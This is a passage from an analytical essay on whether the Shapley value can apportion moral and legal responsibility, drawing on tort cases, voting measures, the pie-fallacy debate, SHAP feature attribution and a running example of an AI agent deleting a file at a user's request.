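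Friedenberg and Halpern calculate each of these individual figures from that member's own beliefs and costs, so the figures are not shares of a single total. Efficiency guarantees the right sum only if all seven calculations use the same beliefs and costs. Friedenberg and Halpern say that society could supply a common set, but their method, like the formula for individuals, does not specify one.

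### Damages in court

Courts often have to divide responsibility by deciding how much money each wrongdoer must pay. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, consider cases in which a victim suffers an injury that later wrongdoers make worse. They define the worth of a coalition of wrongdoers as the damage its members would have caused without the others.

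One of their cases is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, a bank employee whose leg had been vulnerable since childhood polio, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised an amputation, and she lost the leg above the knee. The court valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008.

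The bank alone would have caused the first sum, but the trust alone would have caused nothing, because without the fall Mrs Webb would not have been its patient. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the bank therefore owes all of the first sum and half of the second, a total of £109,949, and the trust owes the other half of the second, £56,004. The court thought the trust much more responsible for the amputation and assigned 25% of the second sum to the bank and 75% to the trust, which brought the bank's total to £81,947 and the trust's to £84,006.

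Ferey and Dehez show that this award is a weighted Shapley value, which drops the symmetry requirement and divides joint contributions in proportion to weights chosen in advance. They argue that it also matches the two-step method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs. A court using that method first divides the damage by causation, then divides any part with several causes by responsibility.

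The match doesn't show that the judges in *Webb* reasoned as Shapley did. Ferey and Dehez call an award unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added. They prove that, for successive injuries, every unobjectionable award is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. Any split in *Webb* in which the bank paid at least £53,945 would therefore have been a weighted Shapley value. The 25 and 75 came from the judges' judgement of fault, which the formula cannot supply.

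Ferey and Dehez have a better argument for the ordinary value. They prove that three conditions determine it for successive injuries:

- The wrongdoers together pay exactly the total damage.
- A wrongdoer who adds no immediate damage pays the same as the next one in the sequence.
- What a wrongdoer pays does not depend on how much damage earlier wrongdoers did.

As a result, whoever inflicted an injury splits its cost equally with everyone earlier in the sequence. A judge can assess these conditions more easily than additivity. But the second condition is symmetry in another form, as Ferey and Dehez point out, so wrongdoers still count as equals under this argument, whatever their degree of fault.

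An unobjectionable award can be impossible when the harm is overdetermined. If either of two fires would have destroyed a house, each person who lit one should pay at least the full value of the house, but the payments may not exceed the loss. The Shapley value still assigns each person half the loss. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply it to three firms that poison a salmon pond. It takes 75 units of chemicals to kill the fish. The first firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. The first firm plus either of the others is enough, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as for the deleted file. The but-for test would make the first firm pay for everything, which Ferey and Dehez think hardly fair.

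They also defend additivity. Suppose A and B together destroy one fish farm, causing a £60,000 loss, and B and C destroy another, causing a £90,000 loss. If a court hears the cases separately, A owes £30,000, B owes £30,000 + £45,000 = £75,000 and C owes £45,000. An additive rule gives the same amounts if the court hears them together, so nobody can gain by merging or splitting the claims. This is a strong argument for additivity when a court is adding up money for separate losses.

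Tort law also aims to discourage harm. Ferey and Dehez report that efficient deterrence can require wrongdoers to pay more in total than the damage they caused, whereas Shapley shares always add up to exactly the damage. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds instead that the Shapley value and the NESS test both give injurers optimal incentives, because the victim receives full compensation. Good incentives would make the Shapley value a useful legal rule, but would not show that each injurer pays what they deserve.

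### Two cars in the snow

The committee example used the agents' beliefs about coordination. Mu and Najib instead use the probabilities of what would happen if some agents acted differently. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would still have left the first car with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second with a 0.6 chance.

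To find the worth of a coalition, Mu and Najib keep its members' behaviour as it was and assume that everyone else acts to make the bad outcome least likely. Here that means braking. If only the first car stays in the coalition, the second brakes, and they crash with probability 0.6. If only the second stays in, the probability is 0.2. If both brake, they crash only if neither manages to stop, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The first car's responsibility is therefore

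½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

and the second car's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The total is 0.88 because a 0.12 risk would have remained even if both had done their best.

Other assumptions about the absent cars change both the total and how it divides.

| What an absent car does | Total to divide | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes to prevent a crash | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
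| Brakes with probability 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Continues without braking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is another form of the fishermen's excuse. If each car takes for granted that the other will not brake, and that nothing would have changed this, no responsibility is left to divide. Mu and Najib's assumption rules out this excuse because it compares what happened with the best the agents could have achieved together. Under this assumption, each of the hundred fishermen gets a share of 1/100 even if they could not communicate, whereas Friedenberg and Halpern would assign almost no blame in that case. The assumption leaves the shares for the deleted file unchanged, because withholding a request or permission is already the best way to prevent the deletion.

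The assumption also gives more responsibility to agents who could have done more to prevent the harm. The first car gets most of the responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to work. But suppose the second car's brakes had been so neglected that it could never have stopped. Its responsibility would then be 0 and the first car's would be 0.8. An owner could escape responsibility by letting the brakes wear out completely. To avoid this, the modeller would have to include brake maintenance as one of the owner's choices. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility, but they hope their method can help to do so.

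### Equal in what respect?

Additivity is less useful for blame than for money. Suppose a driver has three routes. The first is certain to damage a fence, and the second is certain to damage a hedge. The third has a 50 per cent chance of damaging the fence, a 40 per cent chance of damaging the hedge and a 10 per cent chance of damaging neither. The driver takes the first. By Mu and Najib's method, the driver's responsibility is 1 for the fence, because the second route would have spared it, and 0 for the hedge. But the driver's responsibility for damaging something is only 0.1, rather than the sum of the two, because even the safest route had a 90 per cent chance of causing damage.

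These results are reasonable, but the separate responsibilities, 1 and 0, don't add up to the 0.1 for "either outcome". Mu and Najib state that responsibility for "either outcome" is exactly the sum of the separate responsibilities if the outcomes cannot occur together and some strategy has a chance of avoiding both. The driver's case meets both conditions, so the claim needs a stronger condition, for example that the same choice minimises both risks. The case doesn't contradict Shapley's axiom, which applies only when the worths themselves add up. The losses from two fish farms do, but two harms often don't if avoiding one means risking the other.

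Symmetry raises a more serious moral problem. The three fishermen who could all talk to one another got 0.27 each. Suppose that A wanted the fish to die in order to ruin a rival, B was the lake's warden and had a duty to prevent overfishing, and C had been misled by an official report that the lake could stand any amount of fishing. As long as every pair could still have reached an agreement at the same cost, the worth function is the same and symmetry requires equal blame, which few people would accept. Young, whose theorem Friedenberg and Halpern rely on, warned that symmetry "calls for a judgment about what should be treated equally" (quoted in Ferey and Dehez).

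Strong monotonicity has the same limitation. It makes a person's blame depend only on what that person adds to the blame of each group, so motive and duty matter only if they change those amounts. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that how far someone departed from a legal norm also matters in law, but they leave this to future work.

Differences in knowledge cause a problem even before blame is divided, because the method uses one set of beliefs at a time. If we use A's beliefs, C is as blameworthy as the others, but if we use C's, nobody is blameworthy, because C thought overfishing was harmless. The axioms don't determine which total to divide when members of a group knew different things.

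### Responsibility for a database answer

The axioms may not settle how to divide responsibility even when no moral differences are involved. Researchers have used the Shapley value to measure how responsible each fact in a database is for a positive answer to a query, such as whether a route exists between two cities. The facts are the players, and a coalition is worth 1 if its facts are enough to make the answer yes.

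In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) examine what the axioms mean in this setting. They keep symmetry and the rule that irrelevant facts get 0. They call additivity nonsensical for yes-or-no queries, where it fails for the same reason as in voting games, and they do not think it obvious that a measure of responsibility needs the transfer property instead. They also question efficiency, which requires the scores to total 1 for every positive answer. Adding one relevant fact to the database can therefore change every other relevant fact's score.

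Without additivity and efficiency, several measures are possible. Bienvenu and colleagues propose a family based on minimal supports, which are sets of facts that are enough for a positive answer but would not be if any fact were removed. In the simplest version, a fact gets 1/m for each minimal support of size m that contains it. Facts therefore score higher if they appear in more supports or in smaller ones. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also satisfy the precise versions of these two requirements, so the requirements do not single out one measure either.

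We apply the simplest version to the deleted file by treating the request and the two permissions as facts. The minimal supports are {U, D} and {U, O}. The user is in both and gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while the developer and operator are in one each and get 1/2. Dividing by the total gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, instead of the Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The scores before division happen to equal Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for this case.

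This critique refutes the claim that the axioms leave only one reasonable measure, but it does not show that the Shapley value is a bad measure. It does not depend on any theory of moral responsibility, because facts in a database have no duties or intentions.

### Putting moral differences into the worth function

Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that every measure in their family is itself the Shapley value of some game, which helps defenders of the Shapley value. In the game for the simplest measure, a coalition's worth is the number of minimal supports it contains. In the deleted file example, {U, D} and {U, O} are each worth 1 and the full coalition is worth 2. Shapley's formula then gives exactly 1 for U and 1/2 each for D and O.

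Defenders can therefore reply that differences in knowledge, intention and duty belong in the worth function. Once two players differ there, symmetry no longer requires equal shares. Friedenberg and Halpern already use the worth function to account for beliefs and costs. Ferey and Dehez instead account for fault by adding weights and leaving the worth function unchanged, but this requires them to give up symmetry and the proof that only one division is possible.

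The reply works for some of the differences among the three fishermen. Suppose the modeller decides that C, having read the report, would have refused any agreement. Only A and B could then have saved the lake, so C gets 0 and they get 0.4 each. If the report had not existed, the modeller could also take account of B's duty, reasoning that wardens cannot use the cost of doing their job as an excuse. The modeller would then ignore what an agreement would cost a pair that includes B. Any such pair would be worth 1, as would all three together, and A and C as a pair would still be worth 0.8. B's blame becomes 0.4, and A and C get 0.3 each.

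Both changes also increase other people's blame. In the first, A's blame rises from 0.27 to 0.4 because C was misinformed. In the second, A and C get slightly more blame because B had a duty. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether responsibility is a fixed amount, so that excusing one person increases the others' share.

A's wish to ruin a rival is harder to include, because it does not change what any group could have done or what doing it would have cost. To make the wish count, the modeller would have to raise the worth of every coalition that contains A by an amount chosen to reflect the malice, and the worth function would no longer measure what groups could have prevented. This method can produce any shares. Someone who thinks that A, B and C deserve 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 can set the worth of each coalition to the sum of its members' figures, and the Shapley value will return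 those figures.

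## Whether the shares should add up to a fixed total

When the modeller excused fisherman C, A's blame rose from 0.27 to 0.4, because the efficiency axiom still required the shares to add up to 0.8. If the shares measure responsibility, then excusing one person can make another more responsible.

### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that no one's responsibility shrinks simply because others are responsible too. But people who talk of sharing responsibility often seem to picture a pie of fixed size, with a smaller slice for each person as more people share it. Philosophers call this mistake the pie fallacy, a name that appears in Lee's teaching note *Responsibility Pie Fallacy* (2010).

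Alex Kaiserman, who developed the argument in 2021, holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between the two. The relations that matter are how much the person's acts contributed causally, how freely the person acted and how well they could have foreseen the result. Other people can affect these relations. If B slips A a drug that causes violent outbursts, A's loss of control, rather than B's guilt, is the reason A is not responsible for the violence.

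Suppose A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. B, another of V's enemies, walks past and relights it, and V dies. A seems less responsible than if the first flame had reached the bomb. Kaiserman's explanation is that A's lighting the fuse was not enough to cause the death, rather than that B took over part of A's responsibility. A's responsibility also seems reduced if a bolt of lightning relights the fuse instead of B. Lighting the fuse was again not enough to cause the death, but lightning cannot take over anyone's responsibility.

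The example suggests that a measure of responsibility should give A the same figure whether or not the other cause is a responsible agent, as long as A's act, freedom, knowledge and causal link to the outcome are the same. A Shapley share meets this requirement if the modeller treats lightning as a player, because A then gets 1/2 in both versions. But this gives lightning the other half, and lightning can't be responsible for anything, so the shares can only be shares of causal contribution. If only people can be players, A gets 1/2 when B relights the fuse and 1 when lightning does, so the measure fails the requirement.

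### Three shootings

The best-known test cases come from Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, who describes two shootings. Kaiserman compares them with a simpler one:

- One Assassin: A shoots V, who dies.
- Two Assassins: A and B shoot V at the same moment, and V dies. Either bullet would have been enough.
- Two Assassins (Hardy Victim): A and B again shoot V at the same moment, but V, unknown to them, could have survived one bullet. The two together are fatal.

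A's Shapley share is 1 in One Assassin and 1/2 in both Two Assassins and Hardy Victim. A single shot is worth 1 in Two Assassins and 0 in Hardy Victim, but the shares cannot reflect that difference. In both cases, efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the two players have equal roles.

Zimmerman thinks A is equally responsible in all three cases. Kaiserman agrees about Two Assassins, and thinks this case alone refutes the idea of a fixed total. A's bullet was sufficient for V's death, just as in One Assassin, and B's bullet did not weaken that connection, so each bullet fully caused the death.

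In Hardy Victim, by contrast, Kaiserman thinks A is less responsible, because A's shot only contributed to causing the death. How much less depends on how much each shot contributed. B's guilt still makes no difference. A would be just as responsible if B had reasonably believed that the gun held blanks, or if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and gone off by itself. A might then be responsible to degree 1/2, with nobody responsible for the other half.

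Zimmerman would object that no shot kills by itself. Even in One Assassin, the bullet kills V only because nothing is in its way and V isn't wearing a bulletproof vest. B's shot in Hardy Victim is one more such condition, and Zimmerman sees no reason why it should reduce A's responsibility when the others do not. Kaiserman replies that people who assign responsibility hold some facts fixed as background, usually the normal or proper ones, and treat only the rest as causes. On this view, V's lack of a vest is background and B's shot is a cause.

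This reply fits ordinary practice, but it makes A's degree of responsibility depend on where we draw the line between causes and background. Credit shares have the same weakness. Suppose we add the computer being switched on as a fourth player in the deleted file example, since the agent could have done nothing without it. The user's Shapley share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, although nothing about the case has changed. The request's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition stays at 1, because the deletion still depended on the request.

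Kaiserman does keep one fixed total. In his thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016), the contributions of joint causes to a single causing of an effect always add up to 1. *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) gives an example with two causes. If the probability of the effect is 0.9 given the first and 0.2 given the second, the first contributes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82, and the second about 0.18. So Kaiserman's dispute with defenders of credit shares is narrower than the phrase "pie fallacy" suggests. He accepts a fixed total for each causing, but Two Assassins involves two causings, and a person's share of one causing is not by itself a degree of responsibility.

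The table shows A's figure on each view, assuming that the two shots in Hardy Victim contribute equally.

| View | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Zimmerman | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Kaiserman suspects Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy as well, because they explain the lower degrees in one-sided votes by saying that responsibility is more diffuse there. They also admit that it may seem more diffuse in a 100–99 vote than in a 1–0 vote, although their formula gives each winning voter 1 in both. Kaiserman's criticism may be fair to the intuition, but it does not apply to the formula. A gets 1/2 in Two Assassins because there is a backup, and would get the same if the backup were a gun that went off by itself.

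Bernstein explains why people can disagree about whether A is more responsible in Two Assassins or in Hardy Victim. If causing a death means producing it, as a bullet does by transferring energy, A is more responsible in Two Assassins, where each assassin fully produces the death, than in Hardy Victim, where each produces only part of it. If causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, A is more responsible in Hardy Victim, because only there could one assassin have saved V by not shooting. She imagines five soldiers who must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. One refuses, and that soldier alone is the hero. Bernstein does not choose between the two readings, and she points out that both make responsibility partly a matter of luck, since the assassins had no control over how hardy V was.

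### Voters who all say yes

Voting theory offers another argument against a fixed total. In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, Felsenthal and Machover (2008) compare two committees of three in which everyone votes yes. One needs two votes to pass a motion and the other needs all three. If the shares must add up to 1, symmetry gives each voter 1/3 in both committees. Yet any member of the second committee could have stopped the motion alone, while no member of the first could. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that a measure of responsibility should start with an absolute figure for each voter, and that relative shares should be calculated by dividing each figure by the sum of them all.

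For someone who voted no, their absolute measure is 0. For someone who voted yes, it is

γᵢ = |Cᵢ| / |W|,

where W contains every winning coalition that we can form from the people who voted yes, and Cᵢ contains the members of W that would lose without voter i. This is Coleman's power to prevent action, applied to the people who voted yes. In the committee that needs two votes, W contains the three pairs and the full committee. Each voter is necessary to two of these four coalitions, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the committee that needs all three votes, the full committee is the only winning coalition, and each voter has a responsibility of 1.

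In the deleted file example, the request is necessary to all three sufficient sets and each permission is necessary to one, so the user has a responsibility of 1 and the developer and operator have 1/3 each. These figures add up to 5/3 because the same set can count for two parties. Dividing each by 5/3 gives Braham and van Hees's shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. This preserves the ratios, but the user's share no longer shows that the user had a veto.

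Felsenthal and Machover also considered counting coalitions that include people who voted no, but rejected this because of cases like the following. A motion passes if a and b support it together with c or d, or if a, e and f support it. Suppose only a, b, e and f vote yes. The votes of a, e and f were all essential, while b's vote was useless without c or d. Counting every possible coalition would still give b 9/17 and e and f only 5/17 each. Counting only coalitions of yes voters gives b 0 and the other three 1 each.

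### Buying another vote

Felsenthal and Machover argue that starting with relative shares leads to paradox. Suppose seven shareholders have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 11. All vote yes. The largest holder then buys one small holder's vote, and everyone votes yes again. The table leaves out the seller after the sale, since a holder with no votes cannot affect the result.

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
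|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions | 33 | 17 |
| Number to which the largest holder is necessary | 33 | 17 |
| Number to which the five-vote holder is necessary | 31 | 15 |
| Number to which each one-vote holder is necessary | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all holders | 69 | 36 |
| Largest holder's relative index | 33/69 = 11/23 ≈ 0.478 | 17/36 ≈ 0.472 |
| Largest holder's absolute measure | 1 | 1 |
| Largest holder's Shapley value | 11/21 ≈ 0.524 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 |

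The largest holder now casts more votes for the motion but gets a smaller relative share. Without the five-vote holder, the largest holder needs every small holder's support. After the purchase only four small holders remain, and each is necessary to one winning coalition in 17 instead of one in 33. Each small holder's absolute figure therefore nearly doubles, which raises the total and lowers the largest holder's fraction of it. If the votes were amounts of poison and the shares determined fines, a polluter could reduce its fine by taking over a smaller polluter and dumping that firm's poison too.

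The paradox comes from giving every coalition equal weight and then dividing by the total. Felsenthal and Machover blame the attempt to divide a fixed quantity according to overlapping figures, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Shapley values also have a fixed total and the largest holder's value rises. A purchase like this can never lower the buyer's Shapley value. In any order of joining where the buyer used to complete a winning coalition, the buyer now arrives with more votes and the players who came earlier have no more than before, so the buyer still completes it.

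Braham and van Hees can also avoid it by treating each of the 16 votes as a separate act, as they do with equal portions of a toxin. Any 11 votes are enough, so each vote gets 1/16, and the purchase raises the largest holder's share from 6/16 to 7/16.

The absolute measure has its own paradox, because adding killers can reduce their total responsibility to almost nothing. In Two Assassins, three coalitions would have killed V, and A is necessary only to the one that contains A alone, so A's responsibility is 1/3. Bernstein gives an example in which 100 assassins each press a button that launches a missile sufficient to kill the victim. She reports that many people think the number of assassins reduces each one's responsibility. But the absolute measure reduces it to 1/(2¹⁰⁰ − 1), less than one part in 10³⁰, and even the sum for all 100 is practically 0. A Shapley share of 1/100 seems low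 for someone who fired a fatal missile, but efficiency at least keeps the total at 1.

### What needs a fixed total

The best argument for efficiency is practical. A court that awards £900 in damages has to decide where the £900 will come from, and a firm with a fixed bonus to distribute cannot give all of it to every indispensable employee. Felsenthal and Machover accept that relative shares may be needed to divide a fixed reward or penalty. Shares also make it easy to compare people within one case, but absolute figures allow the same comparison without a fixed total. In the case of the deleted file, the user's absolute figure is three times the developer's.

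Shares of a fixed total are a poor guide to choosing what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this with a rescue in which it takes four people to save 100 trapped miners. Four others are already willing to go, and I could save ten people elsewhere by myself. If I join the rescue, my share is a fifth of the 100 lives, or 20, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive without me, and the ten will die if I join. In another version, only three others are available and I could save 50 people elsewhere. My share of the rescue is now only 25 lives, but if I leave to save the 50, all 100 miners die.

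I will choose correctly if I go by the difference my joining makes, which is 0 lives in the first case and 100 in the second. In the second case, each of the four rescuers makes a difference of 100, for a total of 400. Shapley's averaging corrects such totals, but it does so by changing the individual figures, which are the information a rescuer needs. This is an objection to using credit shares to plan a rescue, not to using them to divide a reward afterwards.

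Counting only the difference each person makes causes a problem when an outcome is overdetermined, since neither killer in Two Assassins makes a difference. Parfit's first solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He withdrew this in *What We Together Do* (1988), arguing that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. By then the idea had become influential. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection by Eggleston, who thinks the original solution makes mere participation matter morally and so conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares.

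Group wrongdoing provides another reason to want an amount of responsibility that can be divided. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An inquiry found many failures in the company's procedures, but the manslaughter case against seven senior employees collapsed, partly because poor internal communication made it impossible to prove that they knew of earlier incidents. Some philosophers infer that a group can be responsible when none of its members is, and that its responsibility must then pass to the members. Kaiserman replies that members may be responsible for failing to fix the procedures earlier. Even if they are not, a fine on the group can cost them money without making them guilty, just as punishing a parent may hurt the children without implying that they did anything wrong.

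### Responsibility, liability and payment

Kaiserman's distinction between responsibility and liability removes much of the disagreement about a fixed total. Responsibility is a relation between a person and an outcome. Liability is what the person may have to pay or suffer as a result, and it can depend on who else was involved. Someone can therefore reject a fixed total of responsibility and still accept that total compensation should equal the loss.

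Kaiserman's thesis shows how this could work in tort law, which he regards as a way for wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done. Suppose negligence by Big Corp and Little Corp together damages Greta's house, and their contributions are 0.4 and 0.6. Under his scheme, Big Corp must pay 40 per cent of her losses and Little Corp 60 per cent. If instead each company starts a fire that would have caused the damage by itself, and the fires reach the house together, both companies are fully liable. Greta can claim all her losses from either company, but once one has paid, the other owes nothing because there is no harm left to repair.

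So even liabilities need not add up to the loss, because the fixed total applies to the payments. In another of his cases, four committee members are liable for 58, 42, 42 and 42 per cent of an employee's losses, a total of 184 per cent, but the employee can collect from them only until the loss is covered. Traditional joint and several liability is similar. As *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains, each defendant is liable for the whole harm, but the victim cannot recover more than that.

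Exact shares become necessary if wrongdoers must divide the cost among themselves. Under English law, a defendant who has paid compensation can recover a contribution from others liable for the same damage, and a court must decide how much. Kaiserman would not allow this in the case of the two fires, because neither company has wronged the other. He admits that it seems unfair for Little Corp to pay nothing when Greta happens to sue Big Corp, but he would leave punishing Little Corp to criminal law. Ferey and Dehez's equal split seems better if the aim is to divide the cost fairly between two equally careless companies.

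Even if the shares add up to 100 per cent, the victim may not receive 100 per cent. If Little Corp is insolvent in the case of joint causes, Greta gets only 40 per cent under Kaiserman's scheme, and he thinks the state should help with the rest. Joint and several liability would make Big Corp cover the shortfall. The American Law Institute sets out alternative schemes for such cases, including several liability and joint and several liability, with or without reallocation.

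*The Proportional Internalization Principle in Private Law* argues that incentives can be efficient even if people don't bear the full cost of what they do, as long as each person bears the same proportion of the costs and the benefits. If deterrence is the aim, a lawmaker should therefore compare how people would behave under different rules instead of assuming that the shares must add up to the whole loss.

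Causal contribution itself remains in dispute. Zimmerman denies that it comes in degrees, while Kaiserman divides it among joint causes. Ordinary judgements alone will not settle this, because when adding a developer lowers people's ratings of the user in experiments, the result is also what we would expect if people commit the pie fallacy. A more useful experiment would replace the developer with a software fault that had the same effect. If ratings of the user fell only when another person was involved, people would be dividing responsibility among agents. If they fell equally in both cases, people would be responding to the causal structure.

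Such an experiment still could not show whether contribution means producing an outcome or making a difference to it. That choice depends partly on what the figure is for. Someone who wants to know whose refusal would have saved the file needs a measure that gives the user 1, whatever the other parties get. If the file's owner is owed £900, the payments must total £900, but that requirement alone does not settle whether the user pays £600, as under Shapley's rule, or £540, as under Braham and van Hees's.

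## Whether the meaning lies in the formula or in the game it is given

The £600 and the £540 come from applying two formulas to the same game. Applying one formula to two different games can change the shares far more. The worth function is the only part of Shapley's formula that refers to the world, so perhaps a share measures whatever the worth function describes. It would measure power if v(S) records what the members of S could do, and causal contribution if v(S) records what their acts were enough to bring about. If so, people who disagree about what the Shapley value measures disagree about which game to apply it to.

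### One prediction, two games

Critics of SHAP have made this argument. In the earlier example with features A and B, only A made a difference to the output, but B got all the credit. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes such results to SHAP's worth function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the worth function is the only cause. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, therefore keep Shapley's formula and replace the game.

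Their game resembles Shapley and Shubik's voting games. A set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, A gets 1 and B gets 0, as in Braham and van Hees's count. In general, a feature gets 0 in this game exactly when it is irrelevant to the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared how the two games rank features on eleven datasets. They scored the similarity of the top five features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average score was 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, 0 for images of handwritten digits, and below 0.6 for nine of the eleven datasets. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the iris dataset but fits most of the others.

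A drawback of the new game is that it does not measure how much the output changes. If a model predicts house prices, a feature that alone guarantees the prediction gets 1 whether changing it would move the predicted price by £10 or £100,000, unless the modeller sets a threshold for changes that matter. Létoffé and colleagues want shares that do not depend on the numbers attached to the outputs. That is sensible for "approve" and "refuse" but less so for prices, where a user may well want to know what moved the prediction away from the average.

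The formula also causes part of the problem. B gets credit because of SHAP's game, in which B changes the expected output, but A gets 0 because Shapley's formula averages contributions of −1/2 and +1/2. A formula that averaged their absolute values would have given A 1/2. In the new game, contributions cannot cancel because adding a feature never lowers a set's worth.

### Three ways to have been able to prevent an outcome

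In their game-theoretic account of responsibility, Baier and colleagues apply Shapley's formula to three different games about the same events. They start with a game tree, which shows who acts when, what each player knows at that point and which courses of events lead to the outcome. They then define three ways in which a coalition can be responsible:

- Forward: from the start, the coalition had a plan that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did.
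- Strategic backward: at some point in the actual course of events, the coalition could have switched to a plan that was certain to prevent the outcome, given what its members knew between them.
- Causal backward: the coalition would have prevented the outcome by acting differently, if everyone else had kept to their strategies and chance events had turned out the same way.

Under each definition, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. The causal definition amounts to the but-for test applied to groups as well as single players.

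In one of their examples, guard 1 can load a gun and guard 2 can fire it at a prisoner without knowing whether it is loaded. Guard 3, who sees what the other two do, can shoot the prisoner with a gun that is already loaded. Guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 shoots the prisoner dead.

The prisoner's survival was guaranteed from the start only if guard 3 held fire and either guard 1 left the first gun unloaded or guard 2 did not fire it. The smallest coalitions that could guarantee this are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. This game has the same form as the one for the deleted file, with guard 3 in the user's place, so the forward shares for guards 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

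When guard 3 had to decide, he or she knew that guard 2 had not fired. Guard 3 could therefore have saved the prisoner without the others' help, so the strategic shares are 0, 0 and 1. The causal shares depend on what guard 3 would have done in other circumstances. If guard 3 would have shot in any case, the causal shares are also 0, 0 and 1. But if guard 3 only wanted to finish what guard 1 had begun, and would not have shot if guard 1 had left the gun unloaded, then guard 1 could also have prevented the death.

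| Reading | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic backward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, guard 3 would have shot anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, guard 3 was finishing what guard 1 began | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Guard 2's 1/6 is a reasonable measure of power, since guard 2 could have fired a loaded gun, but it would be an absurd measure of how much guard 2 contributed to the death.

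A coin game shows why Baier and colleagues separate the two backward readings. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each secretly choose a side of a coin. In mode B, someone tosses a coin in the open and player 3 then chooses a side. The outcome to explain is that the two sides don't match.

Suppose player 1 chooses mode A, player 2 picks heads and player 3 picks tails, and that player 3 would have matched the coin in mode B. Any one of them would have prevented the mismatch by choosing differently, so the causal shares are 1/3 each. But no one could have known this at the time. Only player 3 together with one of the others could have been certain of a match, so the strategic shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

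For the ten marksmen with one live bullet, the forward and strategic readings give each marksman 1/10, and the causal reading gives 1 to the one who fired it. These shares equal Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively, so it may seem that changing the game is enough to turn one concept into the other.

The match depends on the marksmen thinking all the rifles equally likely to be live. If they all knew that one rifle had a 91 per cent chance of holding the live bullet and the others 1 per cent each, the degree of blame would be 0.91 for the marksman with that rifle and 0.01 for each of the others. Their forward and strategic shares would still be 1/10 each, because only all ten together could be certain of sparing the prisoner. A worth function that assigns value only to certain prevention cannot represent these differences in risk.

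Baier and colleagues intend their values to compare players within one game, not across readings, courses of events or models, so Guard 1's values of 1/6 and 0 do not contradict each other. But the formula still matters once the game is fixed. When Baier and colleagues adapt Chockler and Halpern's formula to the forward reading of the coin game, all three players get 1/2, because the smallest responsible coalition containing each player has two members. Shapley's formula gives player 3 four times as much as either of the others, because player 3 belongs to both two-member responsible coalitions and the others belong to one each.

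In games like these, where worths are 0 or 1 and never fall as players join, the game determines who gets a positive figure under Shapley's formula, Braham and van Hees's count or this adapted degree of responsibility, but how much each player gets also depends on the formula. The claim that only the game matters is therefore partly right. Since a modeller can always build a game that yields the desired shares, the fact that they are the Shapley value of some game does not support them unless someone can check the worths independently of the shares.

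### The deletion without the operator's permission

In the original deleted file example, all three conditions were present, so the game for the rule and the game for the conditions actually present were the same. Suppose instead that the operator's system prompt does not permit deletion. The user asks for the deletion, the developer's default permits it, and the agent deletes the file as before.

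The rule has not changed, so its shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But only the request and the default were present, and both were necessary. In a game with just these two players, each gets a share of 1/2. The default's degree of responsibility also rises from 1/2 to 1, because it is now a but-for cause.

| Reading | User | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares under the rule (forward) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
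| Shares of the conditions present (causal backward) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strategic backward, developer acted first | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
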